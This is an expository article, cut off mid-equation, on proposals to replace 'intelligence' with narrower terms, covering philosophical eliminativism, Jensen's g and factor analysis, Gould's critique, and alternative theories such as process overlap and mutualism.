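# Proposals to replace the word "intelligence" with names for specific capabilities

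## What it means to give up a word, and the statistics behind "g"

"Intelligence" is the everyday English word for being good at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists adopted it for whatever their mental tests measure, and in the 1950s computer scientists used it to name a new field, artificial intelligence (AI). Some people in both fields, and some lawyers and campaigners outside them, now propose replacing it with more exact language. Their proposed replacements include a statistical quantity, a list of abilities, a technical process and a plain statement of what a system can do.

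These proposals are easy to confuse. A psychologist who avoids the word "intelligence" in research papers about schoolchildren may have no objection to the phrase "artificial intelligence", and a campaigner who refuses to write "AI" may be happy for psychologists to keep giving intelligence tests.

### Word, concept and phenomenon

A word is a sound or a string of letters. A concept is the way of sorting things that people have in mind when they use the word, and the phenomenon is whatever in the world they are trying to talk about. Chemists, for example, have several concepts of an acid, and Taylor and Vickers (2016) point out in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism* that chemists no longer treat any one of them as the correct one. On Arrhenius's concept, an acid releases hydrogen ions in water. On the Brønsted-Lowry concept, it gives a proton to another molecule, and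 on Lewis's, it accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride has no proton to give, so it is an acid in Lewis's sense but not in the Brønsted-Lowry sense. Chemists could drop the word "acid" and keep all three concepts, and vinegar would still dissolve chalk if they dropped the concepts too.

Eliminativism about a word is the proposal to stop using it in some kind of discourse. Some philosophers have proposed this for "emotion" in scientific psychology, because they think the states it covers are too different from one another to form a scientific category. This view doesn't require them to deny that people get angry.

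Replacing a word means dropping it and using one or more exact terms instead. Biologists who replace "species" might write "biospecies" for groups of organisms that interbreed and "phylospecies" for groups that share a line of descent. The two terms aren't always interchangeable, since some organisms do not interbreed.

Restriction means keeping a word for one use and banning it from another. Taylor and Vickers suggest restricting "hard". People would still use it in daily life, but a materials scientist comparing how easily two alloys scratch with how easily they dent should write about scratching and denting instead.

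The proposals about "intelligence" mix these approaches. In *The g Factor* (1998), the psychologist Arthur Jensen wants to restrict the word's use. The Center on Privacy and Technology, a research and advocacy group at Georgetown University's law school in Washington, has changed its own vocabulary. Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, has proposed a new and deliberately silly name. People who test AI systems, and legislators who write rules about particular uses of software, mostly do not campaign against any word, but have found ways to work that depend little on "intelligence".

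| Who | Which word | In what setting | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen | "Intelligence" | Science about differences between people; he keeps the word for comparing species | Measured abilities and the factors behind them, above all g |
| Supporters of ability profiles | "Intelligence" as a single total | Research and test reports on people | Separate scores on several abilities |
| Georgetown Center on Privacy and Technology | "Artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" | The center's own work | A description of the particular technology and of who makes and uses it |
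| Quintarelli | "Artificial intelligence" | Public discussion | "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences" (SALAMI) |
| Capability evaluators | "Intelligence" as a summary of an AI system | Test reports on AI systems | Named capabilities: what a system can do under stated test conditions |
| Function-based laws | "Artificial intelligence" as the trigger for legal duties | Statutes and regulations | The function the software performs, such as scoring job applicants |

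### Grounds for dropping a scientific term

Philosophers of science have worked out most of the arguments for dropping a term while writing about words other than "intelligence". In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), Edouard Machery argues that psychologists should drop the term "concept". Psychologists use "a concept of dogs" to mean the knowledge about dogs that a person calls up by default when sorting things or drawing conclusions. Machery argues that this knowledge comes in at least three kinds. A prototype is knowledge of what is typical of dogs, exemplars are memories of particular dogs, and a theory is a set of beliefs about what causes dogs to be the way they are.

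Machery's evidence is that different experiments need different kinds of concept to explain them. In many studies people generalise from one category to another by similarity, which fits prototypes or exemplars. But when researchers put such questions to landscapers, park workers and other tree experts, they often reasoned from causal mechanisms instead. Machery and a colleague also found that many participants would accept both "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". The share who accepted such a contradiction ranged from 20% to 80% across the sentence pairs they tested. Machery takes this as a sign that people have two separate concepts of a tomato, though he acknowledges that there are other explanations.

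If Machery is right, "concept" does not name a natural kind, meaning a class whose members share many properties for a common causal reason, so that what scientists learn about a few of them holds for the rest. He thinks this creates only a presumption against the word, which should be eliminated unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Keeping it may make communication easier, but it may also lead researchers to look for common features that do not exist. He thinks little would be lost by dropping "concept", because psychologists who need a general term can say "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition".

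A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* judged that the argument falls far short of supporting so drastic a conclusion. The fallback phrase is also a weak point, because it is itself a general term, and if psychologists would keep using it, they evidently need one. In *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, Ramsey objects instead to the label "eliminativism", which philosophers have long used for the much bolder claim that some supposed thing, such as belief, does not exist. Ramsey thinks Machery is only dissolving a category.

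Taylor and Vickers start from what they call conceptual fragmentation rather than from natural kinds. A term has fragmented when people once assumed it had a single meaning, have since found several with none privileged, and use different definitions for different theoretical purposes. "Intelligence" is third on their list of examples. On their account, fragmentation begins when researchers look for the definition of a term and find counterexamples to every candidate. Eventually they stop asking which definition is correct and start asking which are useful, and they find that several are, for different purposes.

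Fragmentation alone does not justify dropping the word. Taylor and Vickers give two rules of thumb for when to drop one. The case for eliminating a term is stronger the more theoretical roles it has, because people are then more likely to talk past one another. It is also stronger the more an argument depends on the term. The extreme case is a question about whether something "counts as" an X, such as "Is this program intelligent?" Both rules depend on context, so Taylor and Vickers recommend dropping a word from some debates and keeping it in others. They believe "concept" has fragmented, but they use it on nearly every page because their argument does not depend on it.

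Taylor and Vickers use a dispute in the philosophy of physics to argue that defining a word, the obvious alternative to giving it up, may not be enough. Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is an inconsistent theory, and Gordon Belot and others denied it. On Vickers's analysis, Frisch and Belot had almost exactly the same content in mind, but the small difference determined whether the theory was consistent. Frisch had stated in print what he meant by "theory", but his critics misread the definition or thought it wrong, and the dispute went ahead.

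That is a good example, but it shows only that definitions sometimes fail. Taylor and Vickers also say that dropping a word needlessly does no significant harm, but they conclude this too quickly in the case of "intelligence". If people who are good at one of the things a fragmented concept covers tend to be good at the others, a general term records that fact and a list of separate terms leaves it out. Machery's test takes this into account because it depends on what the members of a class have in common. The two tests can therefore give different results for "intelligence", which might be thoroughly ambiguous even though the abilities it covers are related.

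Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, argues for abandoning "democracy" and "democratic" altogether, because their meaning and use are defective and better alternatives are easy to find. *Keep using "democracy" in political theory* (2025) disputes his arguments as they apply to that discipline. Kazankov, in a doctoral thesis, examines a common argument for abandoning a word, which is that it refers to something other than what its users, on reflection, want it to refer to. He concludes that this mismatch justifies giving up the word only under rather demanding conditions.

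### Barring the word and restating the dispute

A smaller step than giving up a word for good is to bar it for the length of an argument and see what is left to argue about. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls this the method of elimination. A dispute is verbal, in his sense, when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

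The method has three steps:

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree, where this disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the original one. Roughly, it is part of the original if settling the new sentence, either way, would lead reasonable parties to settle the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute had substance, and the parties can get on with that. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

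Two people arguing over whether an accused man is a murderer will still disagree about whether he used the knife if they stop using the word "murderer". An argument over whether Pluto is a planet may end once the word "planet" is given up, because both sides agree about Pluto's size and orbit.

Two engineers who disagree about whether a chatbot is intelligent can also try doing without the word. They might find that only one of them expects the chatbot to handle a new kind of problem, which is a real disagreement they can test. Or they might find that they predict the same score on every test either can think of. Chalmers has a variant for arguments about definitions. Each side gives its definition a separate label, say "intelligence-1" and "intelligence-2", and they ask whether they disagree about anything that involves either.

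Each result of the test applies only to a dispute between particular people. Two people can have a verbal dispute over the same sentence that another pair disputes substantively, so one result can't show that a word should be dropped. A case for dropping "intelligence" would need many verbal disputes over the word, and some reason to expect more.

Chalmers allows that barring a word can fail as a test when the language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral term, barring it would leave people unable to express a moral disagreement, but wouldn't show that the disagreement was verbal. He thinks this is rare in English and happens only with very basic concepts. He also accepts that some verbal disputes are worth having. Whether an act counts as "torture" affects how people judge it, and what counts as "murder" determines what a court does. Disputes over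 "artificial intelligence" can matter for similar reasons, since the term appears in statutes and advertising. Two people can agree on every fact about a product and still have good reason to argue about whether the law should call it AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on reasoning and AI, described a similar exercise in a blog post, *Taboo Your Words*, named after a party game. Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When neither may use the word "sound", it turns out that Albert means vibrations in the air and Barry means somebody's experience of hearing. Yudkowsky also suggests trying the exercise on people who seem to agree, though he did not run this experiment. He guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether there will be artificial intelligence in thirty years. If they had to describe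 what they expect without using that term, "computers" or "think", their predictions might turn out to be quite different.

He is stricter than Chalmers in warning against inventing a new word to serve the same purpose as the old one. He wants people to describe what they would observe and how the thing works inside. By that standard, merely changing the label gains nothing, so SALAMI would fail if people came to use it just as they now use "AI". The term g meets the standard only if the people who use it keep in mind the procedure that defines it.

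### Correlation, factors and g

That procedure starts with abilities, which Jensen defines as kinds of performance that a person can repeat, that someone can score against an objective standard, and that carry over to similar items. A woman who repeats seven digits after hearing them once has not yet shown an ability, because they might be a telephone number she already knows. She has shown one if she can repeat new sets of digits in, say, three trials out of four.

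A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how two sets of scores from the same group of people are related. It is +1 when the scores rise in perfect step, near 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

A factor is a variable that nobody observes directly. Statisticians infer it from the correlations among many measurements, and it summarises what those measurements share. The loading of a test is its correlation with the factor. When a set of tests has only one factor in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings, and this makes it possible to work backwards. Take three tests, X, Y and Z, with these correlations:

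- X and Y: 0.63
- X and Z: 0.45
- Y and Z: 0.35

The loading of X is √(0.63 × 0.45 ÷ 0.35) = √0.81 = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 for Y and 0.5 for Z. Multiplying the loadings in pairs reproduces all three correlations exactly.

The same formula can give an impossible result. With correlations of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, it gives X a loading of 1.2, but a loading is a correlation and cannot exceed 1. One factor then cannot explain all three correlations, and X and Y must share something that Z lacks.

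Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who invented the method, first tried it on 22 schoolboys. He had their ranks in five school subjects, based on teachers' ratings, and he measured how well each boy could tell musical pitches apart. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive. Oddly, pitch discrimination correlated more strongly with Classics (0.66) than with Music (0.40). Jensen reworks the data as follows, where the last column shows each loading multiplied by the loading for Classics.

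| Measure | Loading on g | Loading squared | Observed correlation with Classics | Correlation predicted from loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.958 | 0.918 | | |
| French | 0.882 | 0.778 | 0.83 | 0.845 |
| English | 0.803 | 0.645 | 0.78 | 0.769 |
| Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.70 | 0.719 |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.673 | 0.453 | 0.66 | 0.645 |
| Music | 0.646 | 0.417 | 0.63 | 0.619 |

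Squaring a loading gives the share of a measure's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor accounts for. The six squares add up to 3.77. Each standardized measure has a variance of 1, so the total is 6, and the factor accounts for 3.77 ÷ 6, or 62.9%, of it. The other 37.1% is partly measurement error and partly variance specific to each measure. The predicted correlations are all close to the observed ones, with an average difference of −0.001, so these data give no sign of a second factor.

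This is weak evidence about the human mind, and Jensen does not claim otherwise. There were only 22 boys, and five of the six measures rest on teachers' opinions. Larger and more varied sets of tests soon revealed more than one factor. By 1909 Cyril Burt had begun to notice that arithmetic tests and verbal tests each correlate more strongly among themselves than with the other kind, although all of them correlate positively. Psychologists use the term "group factor" for what the tests in such a cluster share.

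Researchers now usually arrange these factors in a hierarchy. John Carroll, who reanalysed some 460 sets of test data, found many narrow factors at the bottom, seven or eight broad ones above them, and a single factor at the top. The top factor is g, the most general factor in a varied set of mental tests given to many people. The results depend somewhat on the method. One technique forces the group factors to be uncorrelated, which spreads the general factor's variance among them so that no g appears. Jensen considers that technique unsuitable for tests that all correlate positively.

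These calculations depend entirely on differences between people. Adding ten marks to every boy's French score would not change any correlation or loading. If all 22 boys had scored the same in French, no correlation with French could have been calculated. The make-up of the group also matters. Jensen reports that zero and negative correlations between test items are more common in small samples and those with a narrow range of ability. The 62.9% is therefore a share of the variation among those particular boys on those six measures. It does not measure how much of a boy's work on a Latin translation was due to g.

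Jensen thinks it is wrong to regard g as a mental process or a design feature of the brain, and describes it as a source of differences in performance. Factor analysis cannot show what produces those differences. Spearman said that he had defined g by its "site", meaning the tests in which it shows up, and had left its nature open. Nobody can work out g from one person's or one machine's scores on a single day, because there are no other scores to correlate them with.

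## Jensen's proposal to use "g" for differences between people

In "The Trouble with 'Intelligence'", the third chapter of *The g Factor*, Jensen proposes that scientists keep the word "intelligence" for what the members of a species have in common and stop using it for differences between people. He does not offer g as a general replacement. Since g summarises how people in a group differ, it can't cover everything that "intelligence" has meant.

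Jensen keeps the word "intelligence" for the whole class of nervous-system processes that allow an animal to adapt to its surroundings, including attention, perception, learning, memory and problem solving. Almost every animal has some of these processes, so a scientist can sensibly compare the intelligence of dogs and chickens. On this definition, all biologically normal people (which excludes people with a defect of the central nervous system) have the same intelligence, because they have the same neural structures and processes.

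An example from the next chapter illustrates the distinction. A man throwing darts hits the bull's-eye once in ten throws at first, and nine times in ten after fifty attempts. A second player needs 200 attempts to get as good. Somebody who watched only the first player could find out a good deal about learning, but not this difference in its rate. If the same two people differ in the same direction on many unlike tasks, there is a factor. Jensen counts learning as part of intelligence in the sense he keeps, but he wants to discuss the difference between the two players without using the word.

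Jensen had earlier applied g to differences between species as well. In *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), he wrote that g could be viewed as "an interspecies concept", and that chickens, dogs, monkeys and chimpanzees could be roughly placed on a scale of it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould quoted the passage in The New York Review of Books that year and objected that these animals do not form an evolutionary sequence.

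### The search for a definition

Jensen's case against the word begins with psychologists' attempts to define it. In 1921 the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked fourteen prominent American psychologists to define intelligence, and each gave a different definition. Lewis Terman thought it was the ability to think abstractly, and Edward Thorndike the ability to give good responses from the standpoint of truth or fact. One contributor complained that so-called general intelligence tests really tested the special kind of intelligence that schools reward. The contributors implicitly agreed that intelligence involved "higher" mental processes rather than sensation and perception, but they agreed on little else. Even that view is hard to reconcile with Spearman's finding that schoolboys' ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated with their rank in Classics.

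Spearman, who had not taken part, wrote in 1927 that the word "intelligence" had become "a mere vocal sound". From then on he avoided it or put it in quotation marks.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with twenty-five experts. They noticed that interest had shifted from testing and schooling towards how people process information, but concluded that "substantial disagreement on a single definition still abounds". Jensen read the replies and thought the experts' agreements mattered less than their disagreements.

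Jensen decided that the search was hopeless and that psychologists should discard the word, as earlier scientists had discarded "animal magnetism" and "phlogiston". The comparison isn't a good one. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and chemists dropped the word because they came to think that no such substance existed. Jensen doesn't think this about intelligence. He keeps the word for comparing species, and he expects the public and novelists to go on using it loosely. His proposal is closer to Taylor and Vickers's proposal for "hard", which materials scientists would avoid and everyone else would keep.

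Jensen also says he has no synonym for "intelligence". He thinks that adding an adjective, as in "practical intelligence", or making the word plural, as in "multiple intelligences", would only make things worse. In the rest of the chapter, he tries to show that a psychologist who starts from observable behavior should never need a word for intelligence.

### From a single act to a factor

Jensen starts with what he calls an item performance, a single voluntary act that other people can observe or an instrument can record. Saying "four" when asked what two and two make, hitting middle C on a piano, and parking a car are all item performances. Tripping on a stair is not, because it is accidental.

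Jensen counts an act as an ability if it is repeatable, scorable and general. Holding a winning lottery ticket is not repeatable. Lifting a 200-pound barbell a foot off the floor for ten seconds is scorable because a person either does it or doesn't, and scoring it requires no judgement about whether lifting barbells is worth doing. For generality, somebody has to decide how much a task may change before it becomes a different task. When a woman repeats strings of seven digits, Jensen presents it as the tester's decision to treat the number of digits as essential, but not which digits they are.

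An ability defined this way can be very narrow. Jensen describes experiments in which people practised repeating digits every day for several months. Some went from about seven digits to 70 or more, but their span for letters stayed at about seven, and their scores did not rise on IQ tests that had no digit-span task. It would have been wrong to describe this as an improvement in "memory", which gives some support to Jensen's insistence on small, exact units.

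Jensen then separates mental abilities from physical ones. A mental ability must not depend on any particular sense or set of muscles. A deaf person, for instance, could read the digits and write them down. Among people without serious disabilities, differences in the ability should also be unrelated to eyesight, strength or dexterity. If they are related, the ability still counts as mental unless its largest loading is on a factor made up of physical measures. The boundary of the "mental" therefore depends partly on a factor analysis, and on somebody having labelled one of the resulting factors "physical". Jensen admits a "zone of ambiguity" but expects few abilities to fall into it.

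These definitions do not require abilities to be correlated. People who were good at one could have been average or worse at the rest. Jensen emphasizes this because it means that the positive correlations are a discovery about people and do not follow from his definition of "ability". He adds that factor analysis does not always produce a general factor. For example, he reports that psychologists have applied every type of factor analysis to personality questionnaires and have never found a general factor of personality.

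The last step takes him from abilities to factors. Suppose that 100 people attempt two test items, and that 35 pass both, 41 fail both and 24 pass only one. The correlation between the items is then 0.52. Jensen warns that this is unusually high for single items, and in another illustration he supposes an average of only 0.10. Small correlations add up, however. The variance of a total score equals the variances of the items plus twice their covariances, where a covariance measures how far two items vary together. The following sum assumes 100 items, each with a variance of 1, and an average correlation of 0.10:

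- The item variances add up to 100.
- There are 4,950 pairs of items, and 2 × 4,950 × 0.10 = 990.
- The total variance is 1,090, and 990 ÷ 1,090 is about 91%.

About 90% of the variance in total scores comes from the items varying together, even though any two items are only weakly correlated. Jensen puts the typical figure for mental tests at 90% to 95%.

A covariance appears only when many people's answers are compared. It is not an act by one person, like saying "four", so Jensen calls it a factor. In his main illustration, he groups 243 items by their correlations into 27 tests, the tests into nine narrow factors, and those into three broad ones, with g at the top. He reaches g without using the word "intelligence", as he said he would.

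### Is disagreement a good reason to drop a word?

The word is dispensable in this one line of research, but that does not show that it does harm there. Jensen's main complaint is that scientists cannot make a concerted effort to study something if they can't agree on what it is, but the history in his own book suggests otherwise. Psychologists invented factor analysis, built the tests and found the correlations during the same decades in which they were failing to define intelligence. Linn (1989), in *Intelligence*, an introduction to a volume on measurement and public policy, noted that agreement among psychologists breaks down when they try to define intelligence, but cited Carroll and Horn's judgement that they agree more than they disagree about the fundamentals of measuring abilities. Both sides can use this evidence, since the research has continued despite the quarrel over the definition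 and evidently without needing one.

In *Intelligence*, the report of an American Psychological Association task force, Neisser (1995) was less troubled than Jensen by the same 1986 survey. Neisser wrote that such disagreements "are not cause for dismay", because research rarely starts from agreed definitions, though it may lead to them. Jensen could reply that sixty-five years of research had not produced an agreed definition. But biologists have made a great deal of progress while using several concepts of a species.

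Jensen's argument is also in tension with his view that formal definitions are conventions, which scientists adopt to get on with the job and which it makes no sense to disagree over. If so, psychologists could simply have agreed to define "intelligence" as g, or, as the Harvard psychologist E. G. Boring suggested, as whatever the tests test. Jensen's reason for not doing this is that popular use has filled the word with value judgements and prejudices. Readers would presumably keep reading the old meanings into it, whatever definition a psychologist stipulated. This seems a better argument than the one about the two symposia, but it depends on how readers behave, and the chapter contains no evidence about that.

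Jensen's advice works well on disputes that are about the word. Some scholars he calls contextualists hold that intelligence is whatever a particular culture values, so a people who lived by hunting might think Einstein unintelligent because he could not spear a wild boar. If both sides give up the word, as in Chalmers's method of elimination, they can agree that Einstein was good at physics and bad with a spear. That still leaves Jensen's question of why full siblings who grew up in the same home differ so much, which he thinks contextualists cannot answer.

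Elsewhere Jensen relies on the word he wants to discard. To argue against psychologists who regard intelligence as a stock of learned skills, he asks the reader to replace "music" with "intelligence" in sentences such as "His mother taught him music". The result sounds wrong, and he concludes that in ordinary English "intelligence" means some quality distinct from learned knowledge. This is a fair point about English, but he could not make it if the word were only a vocal sound.

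### What g leaves out

IQ tests measure g only roughly, though people often treat g as the scientific name for what they measure. If two tests measure g equally well and share nothing else, the correlation between them is the square of either test's g loading. Jensen reports an average correlation of 0.77 between IQ tests, which gives a loading of 0.88. That is probably too high, because two IQ tests may also share narrower factors, such as verbal ability. For tests that seem to have no narrower factor in common, he gives a correlation of 0.69, which implies a loading of 0.83. In that case, g accounts for 69% of the variance in scores, and narrower abilities and error account for the other 31%. If a person is outstanding only at picturing shapes in space, most of that talent is outside g.

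Some questions about intelligence are not about g. Gould drew attention to a chart in Jensen's 1980 book showing that American children who took the Stanford-Binet test in 1972 averaged 106.3 by the standards of 1937, when the average was 100. People might ask whether the 1972 children were more intelligent than those of 1937, but an equal rise for every child would not have changed the g loadings. A psychologist who follows Jensen's rule can report that average scores rose by about six points and look for causes in schooling, nutrition or television. Perhaps that is all anybody should say, but it does not restate the question of whether the children were more intelligent.

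Linda Gottfredson, an American researcher who came to the subject from sociology, writes in *g Theory* (2018) that "intelligence" is no longer a scientifically useful concept, partly because scholars keep applying the word to more kinds of aptness, such as physical coordination and the regulation of emotions. She says that the phenomenon is now best identified as g, whereas Jensen refuses to name a replacement for "intelligence". For lay readers, she describes g as a very general capacity that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly.

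Jensen thinks it is a mistake to describe g as "abstract reasoning" or "problem solving". These terms describe the items in certain tests, he argues, and a combined score from several tests with neither feature can have just as high a loading on g. He compares the mistake to confusing a tree's girth with a tape measure because the tape measures girth better than a yardstick does.

So two of the strongest supporters of g disagree about how close it is to the everyday meaning of "intelligence". Jensen seems right about the calculation, which produces a set of correlations and not a description of reasoning. Gottfredson's description might still be a good interpretation, since the tests with the highest loadings mostly require people to work out relations between things. But it would need its own evidence, and to the extent that it succeeds, it restores much of what people already meant by "intelligence".

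### The charge that g treats a statistic as a thing

Gould's best-known objection is that psychologists had "reified" g, or mistaken a mathematical abstraction for a real object. In his review in The New York Review of Books, he supported this charge with a geometric argument. Each test can be drawn as a line from a common point, with a small angle between two lines if the tests correlate strongly. Spearman's g is the axis that runs closest to all the lines at once. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone, who had been one of the fourteen in 1921, pointed out that the axis doesn't have to go there. It can be turned until it lies near the verbal tests, with a second axis at right angles to it near the arithmetic tests. The correlations stay the same, but g disappears. Gould asked how something could be considered real if its existence depends on the choice of axes.

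He also argued that a correlation does not show what causes it. People who do well on one test may do well on others because of something inborn, or because they had good schools and enough to eat.

Jensen's reply to the geometric argument is that the tests correlate positively wherever the axes are placed. Axes at right angles only spread the general factor among themselves. Axes drawn straight through the clusters of tests are less than 90° apart, so they correlate with each other, and g reappears as what they share. In his diagram the angle is 55°, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.57. Gould knew of this reply from the 1980 book and answered that g in this indirect form is usually weak, whereas Jensen needed it to be the largest source of differences. Jensen reports that virtually all researchers in the field had come to accept a hierarchy of factors dominated by g.

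Jensen agrees that a factor is not a thing. He calls it a construct, like gravitation, magnetism or potential energy, and says gravity is as real as the chair he is sitting in. Carroll (1995), in a commentary on Gould's 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*, defends factor analysis along similar lines. He argues that using a noun for a factor does not make it a physical object, and that whether it causes anything is a hypothesis researchers have to check by other means. Carroll allows that Spearman may deserve some blame for reification. He also mentions in passing that he prefers to say "cognitive abilities" rather than "intelligence".

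Gravity is a somewhat too favourable comparison for g. A physicist can calculate the pull on a single stone from its mass and its distance from the earth, but no law of g applies to a single person. A price index might be a closer comparison, because it summarises many prices that tend to move together, and economists can investigate what drives it without believing that it is an object. Jensen himself likens g to a computer's central processing unit two sentences after warning that it is not a design feature of the brain, so it is understandable if readers come away thinking of g as a component.

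The London psychologist Hans Eysenck tried a different defence in a letter to The New York Review of Books in October 1980. He claimed that reaction times and the brain's electrical responses to simple stimuli correlate with IQ as highly as IQ tests do with one another. This would have been strong evidence that g reflects something in the nervous system. Gould replied with figures from Jensen's book. The two IQ tests Eysenck meant correlate at about 0.8, while IQ and reaction time typically correlate at between −0.3 and −0.4. The correlation between IQ and the brain responses averaged −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variance in IQ. Gould added that even a strong correlation would not show that g is inborn, because childhood nutrition might affect both the brain and the test scores.

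Psychologists can still use g as a summary of correlations despite all this, but they have reason to watch for people who treat the summary as a cause. People can do the same with "intelligence" just as easily, though g may encourage it because a single italic letter looks like a quantity from physics.

Theorists disagree about what g means. Neisser lists some who have described it as a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, an ability to reason abstractly and an index of how fast neurons work. This looks much like the situation in 1921, but Jensen has an advantage because researchers who disagree about what lies behind g can calculate the same loadings from the same test scores and argue about the cause, while Terman and Thorndike had no such common object.

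Much of the hostility to Jensen came from his 1969 article on IQ and schooling. As Gould describes it, the article maintained that the difference in average IQ between Black and white Americans was largely innate. Gould's central objection was that heritability within a group does not show what causes a difference between groups. For example, height may be highly heritable among people who are very short because of poor nutrition. The objection is sound, and the dispute made many readers suspicious of everything Jensen wrote about mental tests. His proposal to use "g" does not depend on his views about race, though. Factor analysis does not explain why people differ, so somebody who rejects those views entirely could still write "g" instead of "intelligence", and the change of word would not affect whether any claim about a group is true.

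### What psychologists went on writing

Few of Jensen's colleagues gave up the word "intelligence" at once. Late in 1999, the year after his book appeared, Jensen spoke at a London symposium, and Bock, Goode and Webb collected the talks in *The nature of intelligence*. Jensen's title referred to the g factor, as did the title of Britt Anderson's talk on animals. But David Lubinski's title began with "Intelligence", and Ian Deary's referred to "psychometric intelligence differences", the use of the word that Jensen had wanted to end.

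By 2018, according to Gottfredson, many intelligence researchers preferred to concentrate on g, which they sometimes called general mental ability, or GMA. She says the acronym appeals to them partly because it is less likely to provoke people who are sensitive about intelligence. That reason has more to do with tact than precision. Test publishers seem to have made a similar choice. Gottfredson says that the main American college entrance tests, the armed forces' aptitude battery and the Wonderlic, a twelve-minute test for job applicants, all correlate highly with g, but that only the Wonderlic is ever called an intelligence test.

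She still uses the word herself. It is in the subtitle of the chapter where she says it is no longer scientifically useful, and she later writes there about "general intelligence" and "maximal intelligence". The hierarchy of factors that is supposed to make the word unnecessary also includes two broad abilities named fluid intelligence and crystallized intelligence.

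## Psychologists who would report separate abilities

Psychologists call the pattern of positive correlations among mental tests the positive manifold. Most of Jensen's critics within psychology accept that the pattern exists, but some deny that a general ability causes it.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) say that g, the general factor, gives an "illusion of explanation". A general factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, so g is a more sophisticated way of saying that the tests correlate. A psychological explanation would have to name the processes behind the correlations, and researchers still disagree about those.

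### Overlapping processes

In Kovacs and Conway's alternative, process overlap theory, a test item usually requires several mental processes. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as verbal or spatial. Others, which they call executive processes, keep attention on the task and shut out distractions. Many tests require executive processes, so people who are weak in them tend to do badly on all of those tests, and the scores correlate. No single process has to be involved in every item.

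The theory grew out of research on working memory, which holds information in mind while a person does something else. In a word-span test, people memorise a list of words. In a reading-span test, they read sentences and remember the last word of each. Both tests require people to store words, but the reading-span test also requires them to manage two tasks at once. Tests of this second kind are better at predicting scores on intelligence tests.

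Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, set out the formal model. A person has some chance of meeting an item's demands in each domain it draws on, such as executive or spatial processes, and the chance of a right answer is the product of these chances. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but spatial strength can't make up for an executive failure.

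Suppose two people each have a 0.9 chance of managing the verbal part of a verbal item and a 0.5 chance of managing the spatial part of a spatial item. They differ only in their chance of managing the executive part, which for each person is the same on both items.

| Chance of managing the executive part | Chance of a right answer, verbal item | Chance of a right answer, spatial item |
|---|---|---|
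| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.475 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The second person does worse on both kinds of item, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.38 to 0.16. Kovacs and Conway use this bottleneck to explain why tests correlate more strongly among people with low overall scores than among people with high ones. The bottleneck also fits the finding that people's worst performances on a task predict g better than their best ones.

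Some experimental evidence supports the emphasis on executive processes. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that people did worse on a difficult reasoning test when a second task occupied their executive processes, but not when it occupied only verbal or visual storage. But it also notes that tests that require combining several relations in mind predict reasoning much better than standard tests of executive control.

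Conway and colleagues admit that the original theory treated the executive system as a black box. They reanalysed three datasets of 243, 234 and 945 people and found a discrepancy between their simulated model and a leading model of executive functions. They attribute the discrepancy mostly to the methods of the earlier studies. That may be right, but it is hard to say what result would count against the theory until somebody specifies the executive processes independently.

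A supporter of g could also say that a set of processes involved in most tests is general ability under another name. Kovacs and Conway answer that the executive system is more like a committee than a single executive. The difference is smaller than it appears, since Jensen also denied that g was a mental process. But Jensen regarded g as a source of differences in performance, while Kovacs and Conway regard it as a result of the correlations between test scores, much as a person's socioeconomic status is a result of their income, job and education.

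Their recommendations for testing are fairly mild. They want a broad set of tests that yields a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which they think is more informative than overall IQ when a person's scores differ widely, as happens most often among high scorers. They still consider overall IQ a useful index, and if testers can use only one measure, they recommend a test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In research, they would drop the idea of a psychological g and look for the causes of the more specific abilities.

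In *A critic with a different perspective*, Lloyd Humphreys, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, objected that psychologists who called certain factors "primary mental abilities" had themselves turned a mathematical dimension into a thing. A factor for verbal ability comes from correlations, just as g does. Kovacs and Conway believe that broad abilities, unlike g, play a causal role in performance, but they need evidence from outside factor analysis to show it.

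### Abilities that help one another grow

Han van der Maas, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues explain the positive manifold by how children develop. A child with a larger vocabulary may find it easier to reason, and a child who reasons well may work out the meanings of more new words. In this account, which they call mutualism, the correlations arise because improvement in one ability promotes improvement in others.

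van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, borrow their equations from ecology, where similar ones describe species that benefit one another. For two abilities, the growth of the first is

dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁Mx₁x₂/K₁

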